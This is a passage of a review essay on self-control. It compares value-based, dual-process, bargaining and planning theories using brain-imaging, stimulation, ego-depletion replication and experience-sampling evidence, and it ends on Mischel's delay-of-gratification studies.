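Decision theorists discuss a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the box, but only if it predicted that the player would leave the thousand. Leaving the thousand is therefore good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Anyone who thinks the player should take both will doubt that the wine drinker should refuse a glass because of what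 her refusal indicates.

Ainslie can answer that, in his account, the evidence from one choice affects later choices. The alcoholic's confidence that she will stay sober is part of what makes refusing a drink worthwhile. If she drinks tonight, she will be less confident tomorrow and have less reason to refuse.

This is a good answer, but it means she can count less as being at stake. In the reputation example, d was 0.375 because the woman learnt which kind of person she was, not because giving in made her weak-willed. Someone who accepts Bratman's objection should count only the later lapses that her loss of confidence would cause, and those may be far fewer. The experiments with suggestions don't separate these lapses from the ones that giving in only predicts.

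The case of the smoker's angel doesn't separate evidence from influence either, because the angel fixes what she will smoke in future, so today's cigarette can be neither evidence about her later choices nor an influence on them. A better test would be a smoker who knows that by morning she will have forgotten whether she smoked tonight. Her choice would still be evidence of her character, but it couldn't affect tomorrow's choice by changing her confidence. If she still had a reason to refuse the cigarette for the sake of her later choices, that reason would have to rest on the evidence alone.

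### Suppression, resolve and habit

Ainslie originally used "willpower" to mean only this kind of bargaining. In 2021 he distinguished it from two other things also called willpower. One is suppression, which means keeping a temptation out of mind, or holding back an urge, so as not to revalue the options. Suppression takes effort, and it doesn't last because the person sooner or later asks whether it is worthwhile. He calls the bargaining process resolve. A person using resolve can look at the temptation and still refuse it because she sees a larger series of rewards at risk. Ainslie compares suppression to a legislative chairman who protects an unpopular measure by refusing to recognise opponents while he holds the floor, and resolve to supporters who attach the measure to a popular bill.

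In his view, a habit is usually a bargain that is no longer in dispute. Someone who runs every morning may stop thinking about whether to go. Missing a run because of a storm does little harm, since that excuse won't apply tomorrow. But if she skips a few because she doesn't feel like running, the habit can end, no matter how many times she has run before. A mere routine, such as dressing in a certain order, can be skipped without this risk.

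Ainslie thinks resolve takes little effort when a person is sure she won't give in, but becomes hard when she has a fairly good excuse and must decide whether to accept it. He cites Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and report that abstaining then is easy, even though some smoke heavily on other days. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept his distinction between suppression and resolve but argue that the easy cases are stable habits produced by earlier resolve. The smokers' Sabbath abstinence fits both explanations, so to decide between them, researchers would need to observe people in the first weeks of a rule they were certain of keeping, before a habit could form.

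### Between value and planning

Ainslie's view is strictly value-based, because the person always takes the option with the greatest discounted reward at that moment, counting any later rewards the choice leads her to expect. A supporter of Berkman's model could add that expectation to the weighted sum as one more attribute. But its size depends on whether she regards the choice as a test case, and she may change her mind about that while deciding. Ainslie therefore denies that anyone could predict her choice from her prior incentives alone. He considers this realistic, but it also lets a theorist explain any lapse by saying that she found an excuse.

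Ainslie's personal rules resemble Bratman's policies, since both cover many occasions and help a person resist a passing preference. But Ainslie and Bratman disagree about why the person should comply. Ainslie thinks a rule has no authority beyond the rewards that depend on it. He also rejects Holton's suggestion that people keep resolutions by refusing to reconsider them, because people sometimes reconsider a resolution while fully aware of the temptation and keep it anyway.

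The two views differ most clearly when a temptation will not recur. Suppose the wine drinker knows that nobody will offer her wine again after tonight. Unless she treats the second glass as a test of her self-control in general, her choice will not affect any later ones, so she has no reason on Ainslie's account to refuse it. She still has a reason on Bratman's account, because tomorrow she would regret losing the evening's work.

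## Does the brain weigh temptation and goal in one valuation?

Most brain research on self-control tests only two of the four views: that self-control is ordinary value-based choice, and that it is a separate process that overrides impulses. Researchers usually scan people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while they choose between foods or sums of money. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nearby brain activity over several seconds. Three regions matter most in this work: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes; the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on their upper outer surface; and the ventral striatum, deep inside the brain.

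### What each view predicts

*Is there a role for higher cognitive processes* describes the usual dual-process prediction that the dlPFC suppresses the response of reward regions to tasty food. If so, the dlPFC should be more active, and the striatum less active, when the dieter resists the burger than when she gives in. Disrupting the dlPFC should make her give in more often, even if she finds the burger no more attractive than before.

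Berkman and colleagues expect taste and health to contribute to a single total value. Some brain region should therefore track how much the dieter wants a food overall, regardless of whether she wants it for its taste or its health, and regardless of whether she resists or lapses. The dlPFC might supply information about health, but it needn't oppose the striatum. Disrupting the dlPFC should make health count for less in her choices.

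A single valuation can involve several parts of the brain. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a model in which five brain systems contribute to choices between outcomes at different times. One system computes subjective value, and another compares the options.

The two views also imply different timing. An override has to follow the urge it stops, so the dieter should lean towards the burger before she corrects herself. In a weighted sum, either taste or health can enter first, and the order can change with her attention.

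Brain scans are less useful for testing the bargaining and planning views. Ainslie's bargaining view also says that people choose what they value most, so evidence for a single valuation would fit it too. Holton's planning view implies that a smoker who refuses to reconsider her resolution doesn't compare smoking and abstaining again. To test that, researchers would have to scan people facing the same choice with and without a resolution, which the experiments below don't do.

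### Immediate and delayed rewards

In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues carried out the first brain-imaging study of choices between sooner and later rewards, according to *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*. The medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum responded mainly when one of the rewards was immediate, and much the same to delays of two weeks and a month. This looked like evidence for an impatient system that competes with a more patient one. The pattern also fits the economists' β curve, which applies the same extra penalty to every delayed reward.

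Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this reading in 2007. They scanned ten people making similar choices and found regions that tracked the subjective value of both immediate and delayed rewards. People usually value a reward more if they can have it immediately, so a region that tracks value will respond more to immediate rewards even if it isn't part of an impatient system. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* makes the related point that regions that seem to respond more to one time scale may be tracking another part of the decision.

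A third result is harder to explain by value alone. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, participants saw rewards due immediately, in 10 days or in 100 days, but didn't choose between them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum did not differ between the 10-day and 100-day rewards. With single payments in Stein and Madden's experiment, people were on average indifferent between $500 now and $1,000 in 266 days. For someone with that preference who discounts hyperbolically, a reward keeps 96 per cent of its value after 10 days and 73 per cent after 100. A signal that tracked only value should therefore change more between 10 and 100 days than between now and 10 days. But since participants in the brain study had nothing to decide, they may have ignored the difference between the two delays.

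The striatum doesn't behave like a purely impulsive system either. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience* reports that part of the striatum was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward than the smaller, sooner one. A value signal could explain this, because impatient people tend to wait only when the later reward is especially attractive.

The evidence from money choices favours a shared value signal, but immediacy may have its own effect. Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 24 people as they chose between two money rewards. They compared trials that included an immediate reward with trials in which they had added the same delay to both rewards. People chose more impulsively when a reward was immediate, and the immediate reward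 produced a larger early response in visual areas. This response could be the start of an impulse, or reflect extra attention that then affects a single valuation.

### Dieters choosing food

In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters who rated foods for taste and health and decided whether to eat each one. vmPFC activity tracked how much the dieters wanted a food, whether or not they exercised self-control. It rose with both taste and health ratings in successful dieters, but only with taste ratings in unsuccessful ones. The dlPFC was more active when dieters succeeded at self-control than when they failed, and it seemed to influence the vmPFC through another frontal region.

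Both sides could cite this result. Kool and colleagues describe it as apparent support for models in which a long-term self overrides a short-term one, but Hare and his colleagues thought that the dlPFC helped include health in the value computed by the vmPFC. In 2011 Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Rangel studied 33 people who weren't dieting and asked them on some trials to think about how healthy the food was. On those trials, they chose much as the successful dieters had, and the same network became active.

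Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014), in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, looked for the same mechanism in choices about money. They scanned 27 people making 216 choices between $25 that day and a reward of $25 to $54 in 7 to 200 days. Someone with a hyperbolic discount rate of 0.01 per day values $40 in 60 days at exactly $25, but values $54 in 60 days at $33.75, so she needs no self-control to wait for the $54. Hare and colleagues therefore estimated from each person's choices how much they valued the delayed rewards, then looked for brain activity associated with waiting, controlling for that value.

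The study found extra activity in the left dlPFC when people chose to wait. A statistical model suggested that the dlPFC also influenced the vmPFC more during these choices, which fits the idea that the dlPFC gives later rewards more weight. However, the value estimates assumed that each person's discount rate stayed constant throughout the session. If someone paid more attention to the later reward on some trials, they would have valued it more than estimated. The extra dlPFC activity could have accompanied those changes in value, caused them, or helped the person override an impulse.

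### The replication and the white-matter check

*Can we have a second helping?* repeated the 2009 experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. Activity in the vmPFC again rose with how much people wanted each food. Among those who showed more self-control, it also rose with health ratings, while among the others it rose only with taste. But the effect of health didn't differ statistically significantly between the two groups, and the original study hadn't reported testing for such a difference.

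The dlPFC finding held up less well. During successful self-control, the better self-controllers showed, if anything, less activity there than the other group. Averaged over the whole region, activity was no higher when self-control succeeded than when it failed.

The team reproduced the original pattern when they chose where to look in the original way. For each person, they picked the point in the dlPFC with the greatest difference between successful and failed self-control, and compared activity at that point. This procedure can create a difference from noise. If 100 points contained only independent random noise, the highest reading would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The team therefore repeated the analysis in white matter, which consists mainly of connecting fibres and where the signal shouldn't differ between success and failure, and found the same pattern.

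The replication has its own weakness, because only 6 of its 80 participants met the original standard for successful self-control, and only 15 qualified after the researchers relaxed it. A real difference between the groups could have been too small to detect with so few people. *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2018) did find a link between dlPFC activity and self-control over food in 41 female students.

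The value signal has more support. Hare and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum consistently rose with the value of many kinds of reward. *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* reports that overlapping regions tracked a food's taste, health and overall value, which would be expected if people combine taste and health when valuing food. But value signals are easier to find in groups than in individuals. *Self control as a value based decision*, a 2024 thesis, describes repeated scans of 18 people. Signals linked to executive function, the management of goal-directed thought and action, appeared in individuals, but value signals were harder to detect.

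The vmPFC does not always reflect a person's goals. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* suggests that when the vmPFC keeps responding to taste despite the person's goal, the dlPFC may represent a value for the food that fits the goal. Greater recruitment of the dlPFC was associated with changes that didn't last once people stopped trying to regulate their choices. If different regions can represent conflicting values for the same food, a signal in one region doesn't show how the brain resolves the conflict.

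### A direct comparison of the two models

Most of these studies test one theory at a time, but Cosme, Ludwig and Berkman (2019) tested both on the same data in *Comparing two neurocognitive models of self-control during dietary decisions*. They recruited 94 overweight or obese adults who wanted to eat more healthily, and analysed data from 90. Each participant had $2 to bid on 30 healthy and 30 unhealthy snacks, knowing that one bid would count. On average they bid 96 cents for a healthy snack and 66 cents for an unhealthy one.

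The researchers used brain activity to predict each bid. Their main dual-process model was

bid = effect of food type + b × (dlPFC − striatum)

and their main value-based model was

bid = effect of food type + b₁ × dlPFC + b₂ × striatum + b₃ × vmPFC

Both models also allowed for differences in how much people bid overall. The table shows how well each model fitted, using a score that penalises extra terms. Lower scores are better.

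| Brain activity in the model | Score (AIC) |
|---|---|
| None | 9753.2 |
| Difference between dlPFC and striatum | 9746.8 |
| The same difference, plus vmPFC | 9717.5 |
| dlPFC, striatum and vmPFC separately | 9705.5 |

The value-based model fitted best. In that model, people bid 4.4 cents more for each extra standard deviation of activity in the dlPFC and 3.1 cents more for each in the vmPFC. Striatal activity made no difference to bids once the model included the other two regions. The dlPFC and the striatum also tended to be active together (correlation 0.52), although in the dual-process model they work against each other.

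These results count against a simple opposition between the two regions. The dual-process equation is a special case of the value-based one, with b₂ = −b₁ and b₃ = 0, and the data don't fit those restrictions. But a dual-process theorist doesn't have to accept the restrictions. Control might have unequal effects on different regions, or it might change the value in the vmPFC before the person bids.

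The task also favours a value signal, because bids measure how much participants value each snack. Regions that track value should therefore predict bids even if self-control relies on a separate override. Cosme and colleagues didn't collect taste or health ratings, so they couldn't tell which snacks tempted which participants. Someone bidding on carrot sticks, for example, may have felt no temptation. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't test which region influenced which. The value-based model predicted bids only slightly better than the main dual-process model, explaining about 20 per cent of the variation compared with about 19 per cent.

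### Why the prefrontal cortex might be busy

If the dlPFC is more active during healthy choices, it may be stopping an impulse or responding to the difficulty of the choice. Hutcherson and colleagues explored the second possibility with their evidence-accumulation model. They assumed that activity depends on how much evidence builds up over the whole decision, so a slow choice produces more activity in total.

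In simulations, healthy choices were slow for someone who cares mostly about taste, so the model predicts high dlPFC activity when she makes them. When she focuses on health, those choices become easier and the extra activity should shrink. By contrast, a theory in which the dlPFC must actively promote healthy choices predicts more activity when she focuses on health.

Hutcherson and colleagues tested these predictions by reanalysing several experiments. In one, 51 men chose between more money for themselves and more for a stranger. Their dlPFC was more active when they chose generously, but this difference was smaller in men who gave more weight to the stranger's money. In another, 49 people were sometimes told to focus on ethics or on their partner's feelings. Generous choices brought extra activity when people chose naturally, but not under either instruction. Similarly, in food choices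 pooled from three samples, healthy choices brought more activity than unhealthy ones when people chose naturally, but not when they focused on health.

This is good evidence that dlPFC activity doesn't simply measure how hard someone is inhibiting an impulse, which makes it a less convincing sign of control. The effects were small, though, and not every prediction held. When one food was both tastier and healthier, the model predicted clearly more activity for choosing the worse food, but the scans showed almost no difference. The findings also concern only the rear part of the dlPFC. Hutcherson and colleagues note that an area further forward tracks taste and health in line with people's goals and might help to change the weights, so the results don't rule out control.

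### When taste and health enter a choice

Scalp recordings and computer-mouse movements can track a choice as it develops, which fMRI is too slow to do. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* reports that taste detectably affected the path of the mouse after 899 milliseconds and health after 1,044, the same order that Sullivan and colleagues found in 2015. The mouse also took a more curved path when participants resisted a tasty food than when they gave in.

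An override could produce that curve, because the hand would start towards the tasty food and then turn. A weighted sum could also produce it if taste enters first or the options are nearly equal in value. In *Decisions in Motion* (O'Hora, Carey and colleagues, 2016), more than 600 visitors to a Dublin exhibition used a mouse to choose between sums of money at different delays. Their movements reflected how much they valued the delayed rewards. Movements should vary gradually with value if the brain makes a single comparison, although an impulse whose strength varied with value might look similar.

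Researchers can also estimate when each attribute starts to affect a choice by fitting a model to choices and response times. *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability* uses a model that gives taste and health separate starting times and weights. When people chose naturally, taste started earlier on average. But in an analysis of 272 people from four food-choice experiments, health started later than taste for only 48 per cent.

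Estimating separate starting times matters because an attribute that enters the decision later can look as if it has a lower weight. In the same analysis, instructions to think about health made health enter the decision earlier and raised its weight, but people who showed one change did not reliably show the other. The instructions changed every ten choices, which makes it unlikely that taste enters first only because people process it automatically. A dual-process theorist could still say that a controller shifted people's attention, but that controller would have worked by changing the valuation.

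Brain recordings may help separate the stages of a choice. *Alpha oscillations and event-related potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction* links different electrical signals to working out a food's attributes and to accumulating evidence for a decision. Participants accepted food less often when asked to reduce their desire for it. A control process that changes how the brain works out the attributes would act before the brain compares the options, while one that blocks a response could act afterward.

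### Why tracking value doesn't show what causes a choice

A region that tracks subjective value may help produce a choice, or it may reflect a decision made elsewhere. Researchers often infer values from choices. Suppose that whenever the dieter wanted a burger, an override stopped her from ordering it. A researcher who saw only her orders would infer that she valued salad more, and any region that registered her final decision would seem to track that value. Participants in *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* took an average of 1.63 seconds to choose, too little time for fMRI to show whether the value signal came before the decision.

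Value also varies with attention and arousal, since people tend to look longer at things they want. To find out whether a brain region affects a choice, researchers have to change its activity and observe the effects.

In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses, a method called transcranial magnetic stimulation, to disrupt activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side made people choose immediate rewards more often, but didn't change how attractive they rated the rewards. Disrupting the right side didn't have this effect. This is the best evidence for a distinct control process, because people seemed to want the same things as before but were less able to wait for them.

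Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues (2018) read Figner's result this way in *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*. Hare and colleagues cite the same experiment to support their view that the dlPFC adjusts the value of delayed rewards during a choice. A value-based theorist could explain the unchanged ratings by saying that people weigh delay differently when they rate one reward alone than when they compare two. That is possible, but it needs evidence other than Figner's result.

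Ballard and colleagues tested whether a control process contributes to the magnitude effect, people's tendency to be more patient when larger sums are at stake. They suggested that large sums lead people to exert more control, so disrupting the dlPFC with stimulation should make people more impatient mainly about large sums. Stimulation reduced the magnitude effect in 26 of 27 participants. It didn't seem to make people choose at random, since their choices became more consistent with their estimated discount rates.

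However, the main analysis found no effect of stimulation on choices between smaller sums, and so failed to replicate Figner's basic result. An analysis closer to the earlier method found a small effect. It also made no difference which side of the brain the experimenters stimulated. Ballard and colleagues rely on Figner's experiment to assume that stimulation does not change valuation, which is the point in dispute. They accept that stimulation may instead make it harder for people to recall large delayed rewards from their past.

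Another stimulation experiment more directly supports the idea that the weights change. Participants chose foods while researchers applied a weak current intended to reduce activity in the left dlPFC. They made fewer healthy choices when the decision was close. In a model of their choices and response times, a greater weight on taste explained this change, while the times at which taste and health entered the decision stayed the same. This inference depends on the model, which had no separate term for inhibiting a response.

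Other regions also affect these choices. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports that disrupting this junction, towards the back of the brain, reduced value-related activity in the dlPFC. So when stimulating one site changes a choice, the effect may depend on activity elsewhere. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over the orbitofrontal cortex reduces delay discounting*, current over the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, made people more patient. Researchers usually expect opposite current directions to have opposite effects, but direction made no significant difference here, so it is unclear whether increased or decreased activity in the region made people more patient.

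*Changing the motivation for mental work with temporal interference stimulation*, a 2026 study, tested a valuation region more directly by using electric fields to target the striatum. Participants chose between options that differed in reward and mental effort. Stimulation made them respond more strongly to both, which suggests that the striatum helps people weigh effort as well as reward. If it supplied only an impulse towards reward, it is unclear why stimulation would also increase sensitivity to effort. But the participants weren't resisting temptation, so the experiment doesn't show that the striatum works the same way when a dieter refuses a burger.

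### An experiment to separate reweighting from inhibition

The existing stimulation experiments mostly use choices in which people would take the tempting option more often either if they gave less weight to health or the future, or if they were less able to inhibit impulses. A better experiment would include choices for which these two explanations make different predictions.

Participants could rate foods for taste and health, then choose between pairs of them with real or sham stimulation of the left dlPFC. Some pairs would set taste against health, as the burger and salad do. Others would differ only in health or only in taste. In the remaining pairs, both foods would have identical ratings, but participants would have practised pressing the button for one of them until the movement became habitual. The experimenters would tell them to ignore this habit when choosing.

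Suppose the dieter gives taste a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0.5. She then chooses the salad over the burger 73 per cent of the time under the evidence-accumulation model with the nearer bounds from the earlier example. The table shows what should happen if stimulation lowers her health weight to 0.3, weakens her inhibition, or doubles the variance of the noise in her decisions. The equally tasty foods differ by 4 points for health, and the equally healthy foods differ by 2 points for taste.

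| Choice | Sham | Lower health weight | Weaker inhibition | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad over burger | 73% | 20% | Below 73% | 62% |
| Healthier of two equally tasty foods | 88% | 77% | 88% | 73% |
| Tastier of two equally healthy foods | 88% | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Food with the practised response | 50% | 50% | Above 50% | 50% |

When the foods are equally tasty, she has no tastier option to resist, so weaker inhibition shouldn't change her choice. The practised response tests inhibition when neither food is better. The table is based on the assumption that she can normally ignore the habit completely, which the sham sessions would check.

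Stimulation might instead raise her weight on taste, as the experiment with weak current suggests. If that weight rose to 1.2, she would choose the salad over the burger half the time, but would still choose the healthier of two equally tasty foods 88 per cent of the time. Her choices from that pair alone couldn't distinguish reweighting from weaker inhibition. But she would choose the tastier of two equally healthy foods slightly more often, 92 per cent of the time, and the practised response would have no more influence than before.

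The experimenters should also ask participants to rate the foods again during stimulation, in case it changes their opinions of taste and health. If stimulation changed only the weights on taste and health, that would count against the idea that this region works by blocking impulses. Shenhav could still argue that a separate control process normally sets those weights, since under the expected value of control theory, people can exert control by attending more to health.

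## Does success come from resisting or from avoiding temptation?

Brain scans have not yet shown whether a dieter who refuses a burger blocks an impulse or gives health more weight, but behaviour provides other tests. If resisting uses up a limited resource, refusing one temptation should make the next harder to refuse. If people reach their goals by resisting temptation, those who succeed should resist often.

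### Does resisting use something up?

Roy Baumeister and colleagues tested the fuel idea in *Ego depletion* (1998). They put hungry students in a room with chocolate and radishes, and told some of them to eat only the radishes. The students then tried to solve puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those who had eaten chocolate. In another experiment, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse at anagrams.

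Psychologists often report such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, the appendix to a meta-analysis, gives the radish experiment a d of 1.79, based on 44 people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average radish eater gave up sooner than 96 per cent of the comparison group.

The meta-analysis *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010) covered 83 studies and found a clear effect. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who co-wrote it, give the average d as 0.62 in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016). They also describe a later meta-analysis that corrected for a bias among small studies and estimated the effect to be close to zero. Small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, so an average of the published ones can be much too high.

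To avoid this problem, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people, under a plan they had registered in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect size of d = 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

Defenders of the theory blamed the result on the task. In the older version, participants first got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then had to override the habit under more complicated rules. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication had left out the step that forms the habit. Discover magazine quoted Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, who said they had approved the method but did not regard it as a definitive test. They promised their own replication with better procedures.

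Vohs later led a much larger study, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Twenty laboratories used the letter-crossing task with its habit-forming step restored, then timed how long people kept trying to trace figures, some of which were impossible. The other sixteen had people write a story, some without using the letters A and N, and then make estimates such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

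The overall d was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. At that size, the average person in the depletion group did worse than about 52 per cent of people in the comparison group. The main analysis excluded 30 per cent of participants under rules fixed beforehand. When everyone was included, d was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

Baumeister argues in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that most failed replications didn't deplete their participants. That is partly plausible here, since the depletion group found the first task much harder (d = 1.64) but felt only slightly more tired (d = 0.24). But his argument doesn't explain the pattern across the two tasks. Writing without the letters A and N raised people's ratings of effort far more than letter-crossing did (3.09 against 0.46), yet the later effect on performance was 0.01 after writing and 0.12 after letter-crossing.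 The depletion effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue, but they reported it after the second task, so doing badly on that task may have influenced their answers.

Longer tasks have produced clearer effects. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a task that requires looking away from a sudden signal instead of towards it. They then measured how well people could withhold a response. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size (d) was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

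| Replication | Laboratories or samples | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), Dang, Barker and colleagues, including Elliot Berkman, tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories using the Stroop task and found an intermediate effect (d = 0.10).

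Baumeister considers the matter settled in his favour. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts the 2025 result but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. He also points out that it doesn't vindicate the many earlier studies that relied on a few minutes of effort. He is right about those studies, because if refusing a biscuit used up enough willpower to matter, experiments with short tasks should have found stronger evidence of this.

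### Which theories the evidence harms

The near-zero results count most strongly against the original strength model, in which a brief act of self-control leaves too little of a limited resource for the next. They are little evidence against the broader view that control overrides impulses, because control could do this without tiring quickly. The expected value of control theory, for example, requires control to have a cost, but that cost doesn't have to rise after five minutes of control.

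The strength model has also changed. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) suggest that the brain cuts back when it is using energy at an unsustainable rate, well before the energy runs out. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) likewise emphasises conservation over exhaustion. That brings the model close to Inzlicht's view that tired people can still make an effort but are less willing to.

The value-based model can represent this unwillingness as a larger penalty for effort. If a long day raises the dieter's penalty for turning her mind away from the burger from 2 to 4, the health weight she needs to choose the salad rises from 7/12 to 3/4. To distinguish this from saving energy, researchers would need a measure of energy that doesn't depend on how hard people try. Baumeister says that people who try harder for a reward are even more depleted afterwards, but a theory in which effort becomes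 more unpleasant predicts the same thing.

These results also weaken motivational theories. Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel had proposed that brief self-control makes people less motivated on the next task, but Vohs and colleagues found no difference in motivation. Critics of the strength model, including Berkman, had emphasized a 2010 experiment with 60 people, in which only those who believed willpower was limited showed depletion. Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, consider the evidence for that finding weak at best. In the 36-laboratory study, people's beliefs about willpower did not change the effect.

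### How often successful people resist

In 2012 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues used experience sampling to study how often people resist temptation outside the laboratory. They prompted 205 adults at intervals for a week to report what they were doing or feeling, and collected 7,827 reports of desires, such as wanting to eat, sleep or check a phone. People acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't resist and about 17 per cent of those they resisted. Resisting therefore seems to work fairly well, although people may try harder to resist the desires they expect to overcome.

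People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported resisting desires less often than others did. Their desires conflicted less with their goals, so they had less to resist.

In a study published in 2017, Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht followed 159 students over a semester. The students named personal goals, reported their temptations and efforts at self-control during a week of experience sampling, and later rated their progress. Those who experienced more temptation made less progress and felt more depleted. How much effort they put into resisting had no detectable relation to their progress.

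The percentages from Hofmann's study show how resisting can work at the time without predicting success later. Suppose one student faces ten temptations in a week and tries to resist them all. At a failure rate of 17 per cent, she gives in 1.7 times on average. Another student faces only two and resists neither, so at a rate of 70 per cent he gives in 1.4 times on average. He gives in less often because he faces fewer temptations, but she would have given in about seven times if she hadn't tried to resist.

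These are correlations, so they don't show that avoiding temptation causes success. The second student might have easier goals, or might never have liked parties much. She might also have better habits. In six studies published in 2015, Brian Galla and Angela Duckworth found that good habits helped explain why people with more self-control did better at things like studying and exercise. Someone who always works in the library after lunch may never feel torn about whether to go.

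### Changing the situation early

In 2016 Duckworth, Tamar Gendler and James Gross argued that people control themselves best by acting before an urge has grown strong. An urge develops as a person enters a situation, pays attention to part of it, interprets what she sees and begins to respond, and she can intervene at each stage. The dieter can choose a restaurant without burgers, ask a friend to sit between her and the kitchen, look away from the grill, think of the burger as a lump of grease, or hold herself back. Duckworth and her colleagues call the first two strategies situational.

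In two field experiments published the same year, Duckworth, Gross and others randomly assigned students to different ways of meeting their study goals. Students asked to change their surroundings, for instance by putting their phones out of sight, met their goals better over the following week than students asked to use willpower. Among college students, this was partly because they felt less tempted. But the students judged their own success and may have guessed which advice the researchers favoured.

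Precommitment goes further by removing or penalising the temptation. In 2013 Molly Crockett and colleagues had men choose between erotic pictures they liked less, available at once, and pictures they liked more, available after a delay. In one condition, the men could give up and take the lesser picture at any point during the wait. In another, they could choose in advance to have that option removed. They obtained the better picture more often when they could precommit, and the most impulsive men benefited most.

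Binding oneself was free in that experiment, but people also accept penalties. As *attentional and motivational mechanisms of self control* notes, Janet Schwartz and colleagues found in 2014 that a financial penalty for lapses can improve self-control. They invited some households that already received a 25 per cent discount on healthy groceries to agree to forfeit it in any month when they didn't raise the healthy share of their shopping by five percentage points. Thirty-six per cent accepted, and their healthy share rose by an average of 3.5 points over six months. Households that declined showed no such increase, but they may have been less keen to eat well to begin with.

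In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered randomly chosen smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up. The experiment compared everyone who received the offer with a control group, which avoids the bias of comparing smokers who chose to sign up with those who didn't. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

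The low take-up has several possible explanations. Naive smokers would see no need for the account, and sophisticated ones might expect to fail and lose their money. *Self control as a value based decision* gives some support to Strotz's explanation, that people want to keep their options open in case things change. In its experiments with 64 and 192 people, participants changed their decisions about precommitment when the researchers changed how volatile the environment was.

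### Why avoidance doesn't settle the dispute

Berkman and colleagues count choosing a restaurant without burgers as self-control, so all these strategies fit their view. But Thaler and Shefrin's planner and Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter would also have reason to use them. Bratman can treat a decision to study in the library as a plan that settles the question early. In Ainslie's bargaining account, a person who doubts she can keep a rule has reason to avoid situations that test it.

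These findings count against the idea that people with good self-control are mainly better at winning inner struggles, but they don't show what happens when someone can't avoid a temptation. A student who avoids nearly every party may still need a way to refuse a drink at her brother's wedding.

Researchers could study that moment by offering to remove the temptation after it has arrived. A waiter might ask the dieter whether to take away the burger in front of her. If she now prefers the burger, as a simple hyperbolic discounter would, she should say no. If she is going to refuse the burger anyway but finds refusing unpleasant, she should accept the offer and might even pay for it. Her answer would show whether her preference had changed or she found it unpleasant to resist. As with Gul and Pesendorfer's menus, it would not show whether a separate process did the resisting.

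### What waiting for a second marshmallow measures

Walter Mischel's experiments with children are the best-known evidence that resisting matters, though they began as a study of attention. In 1970 Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen asked 32 nursery-school children to wait up to 15 minutes for a treat they preferred. The children could ring for the experimenter at any time and get the less preferred one. They waited one minute on average with both treats in view and about 11 with neither in view. In later experiments, children who thought about something fun waited a long time even with the treats in front of them, while those who thought about the treats gave up quickly even when they couldn't see them.

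So the same child might look patient or impulsive depending on where the experimenter put the food. The test became famous because, when Mischel's group contacted the families years later, the children who had waited longer tended to be doing better at school. Among 35 children who had waited with the treats in view and no advice on what to think about, waiting time correlated with scores on American college entrance tests at 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for mathematics. Most of these children attended a nursery at Stanford University, so they were not typical of children in general.

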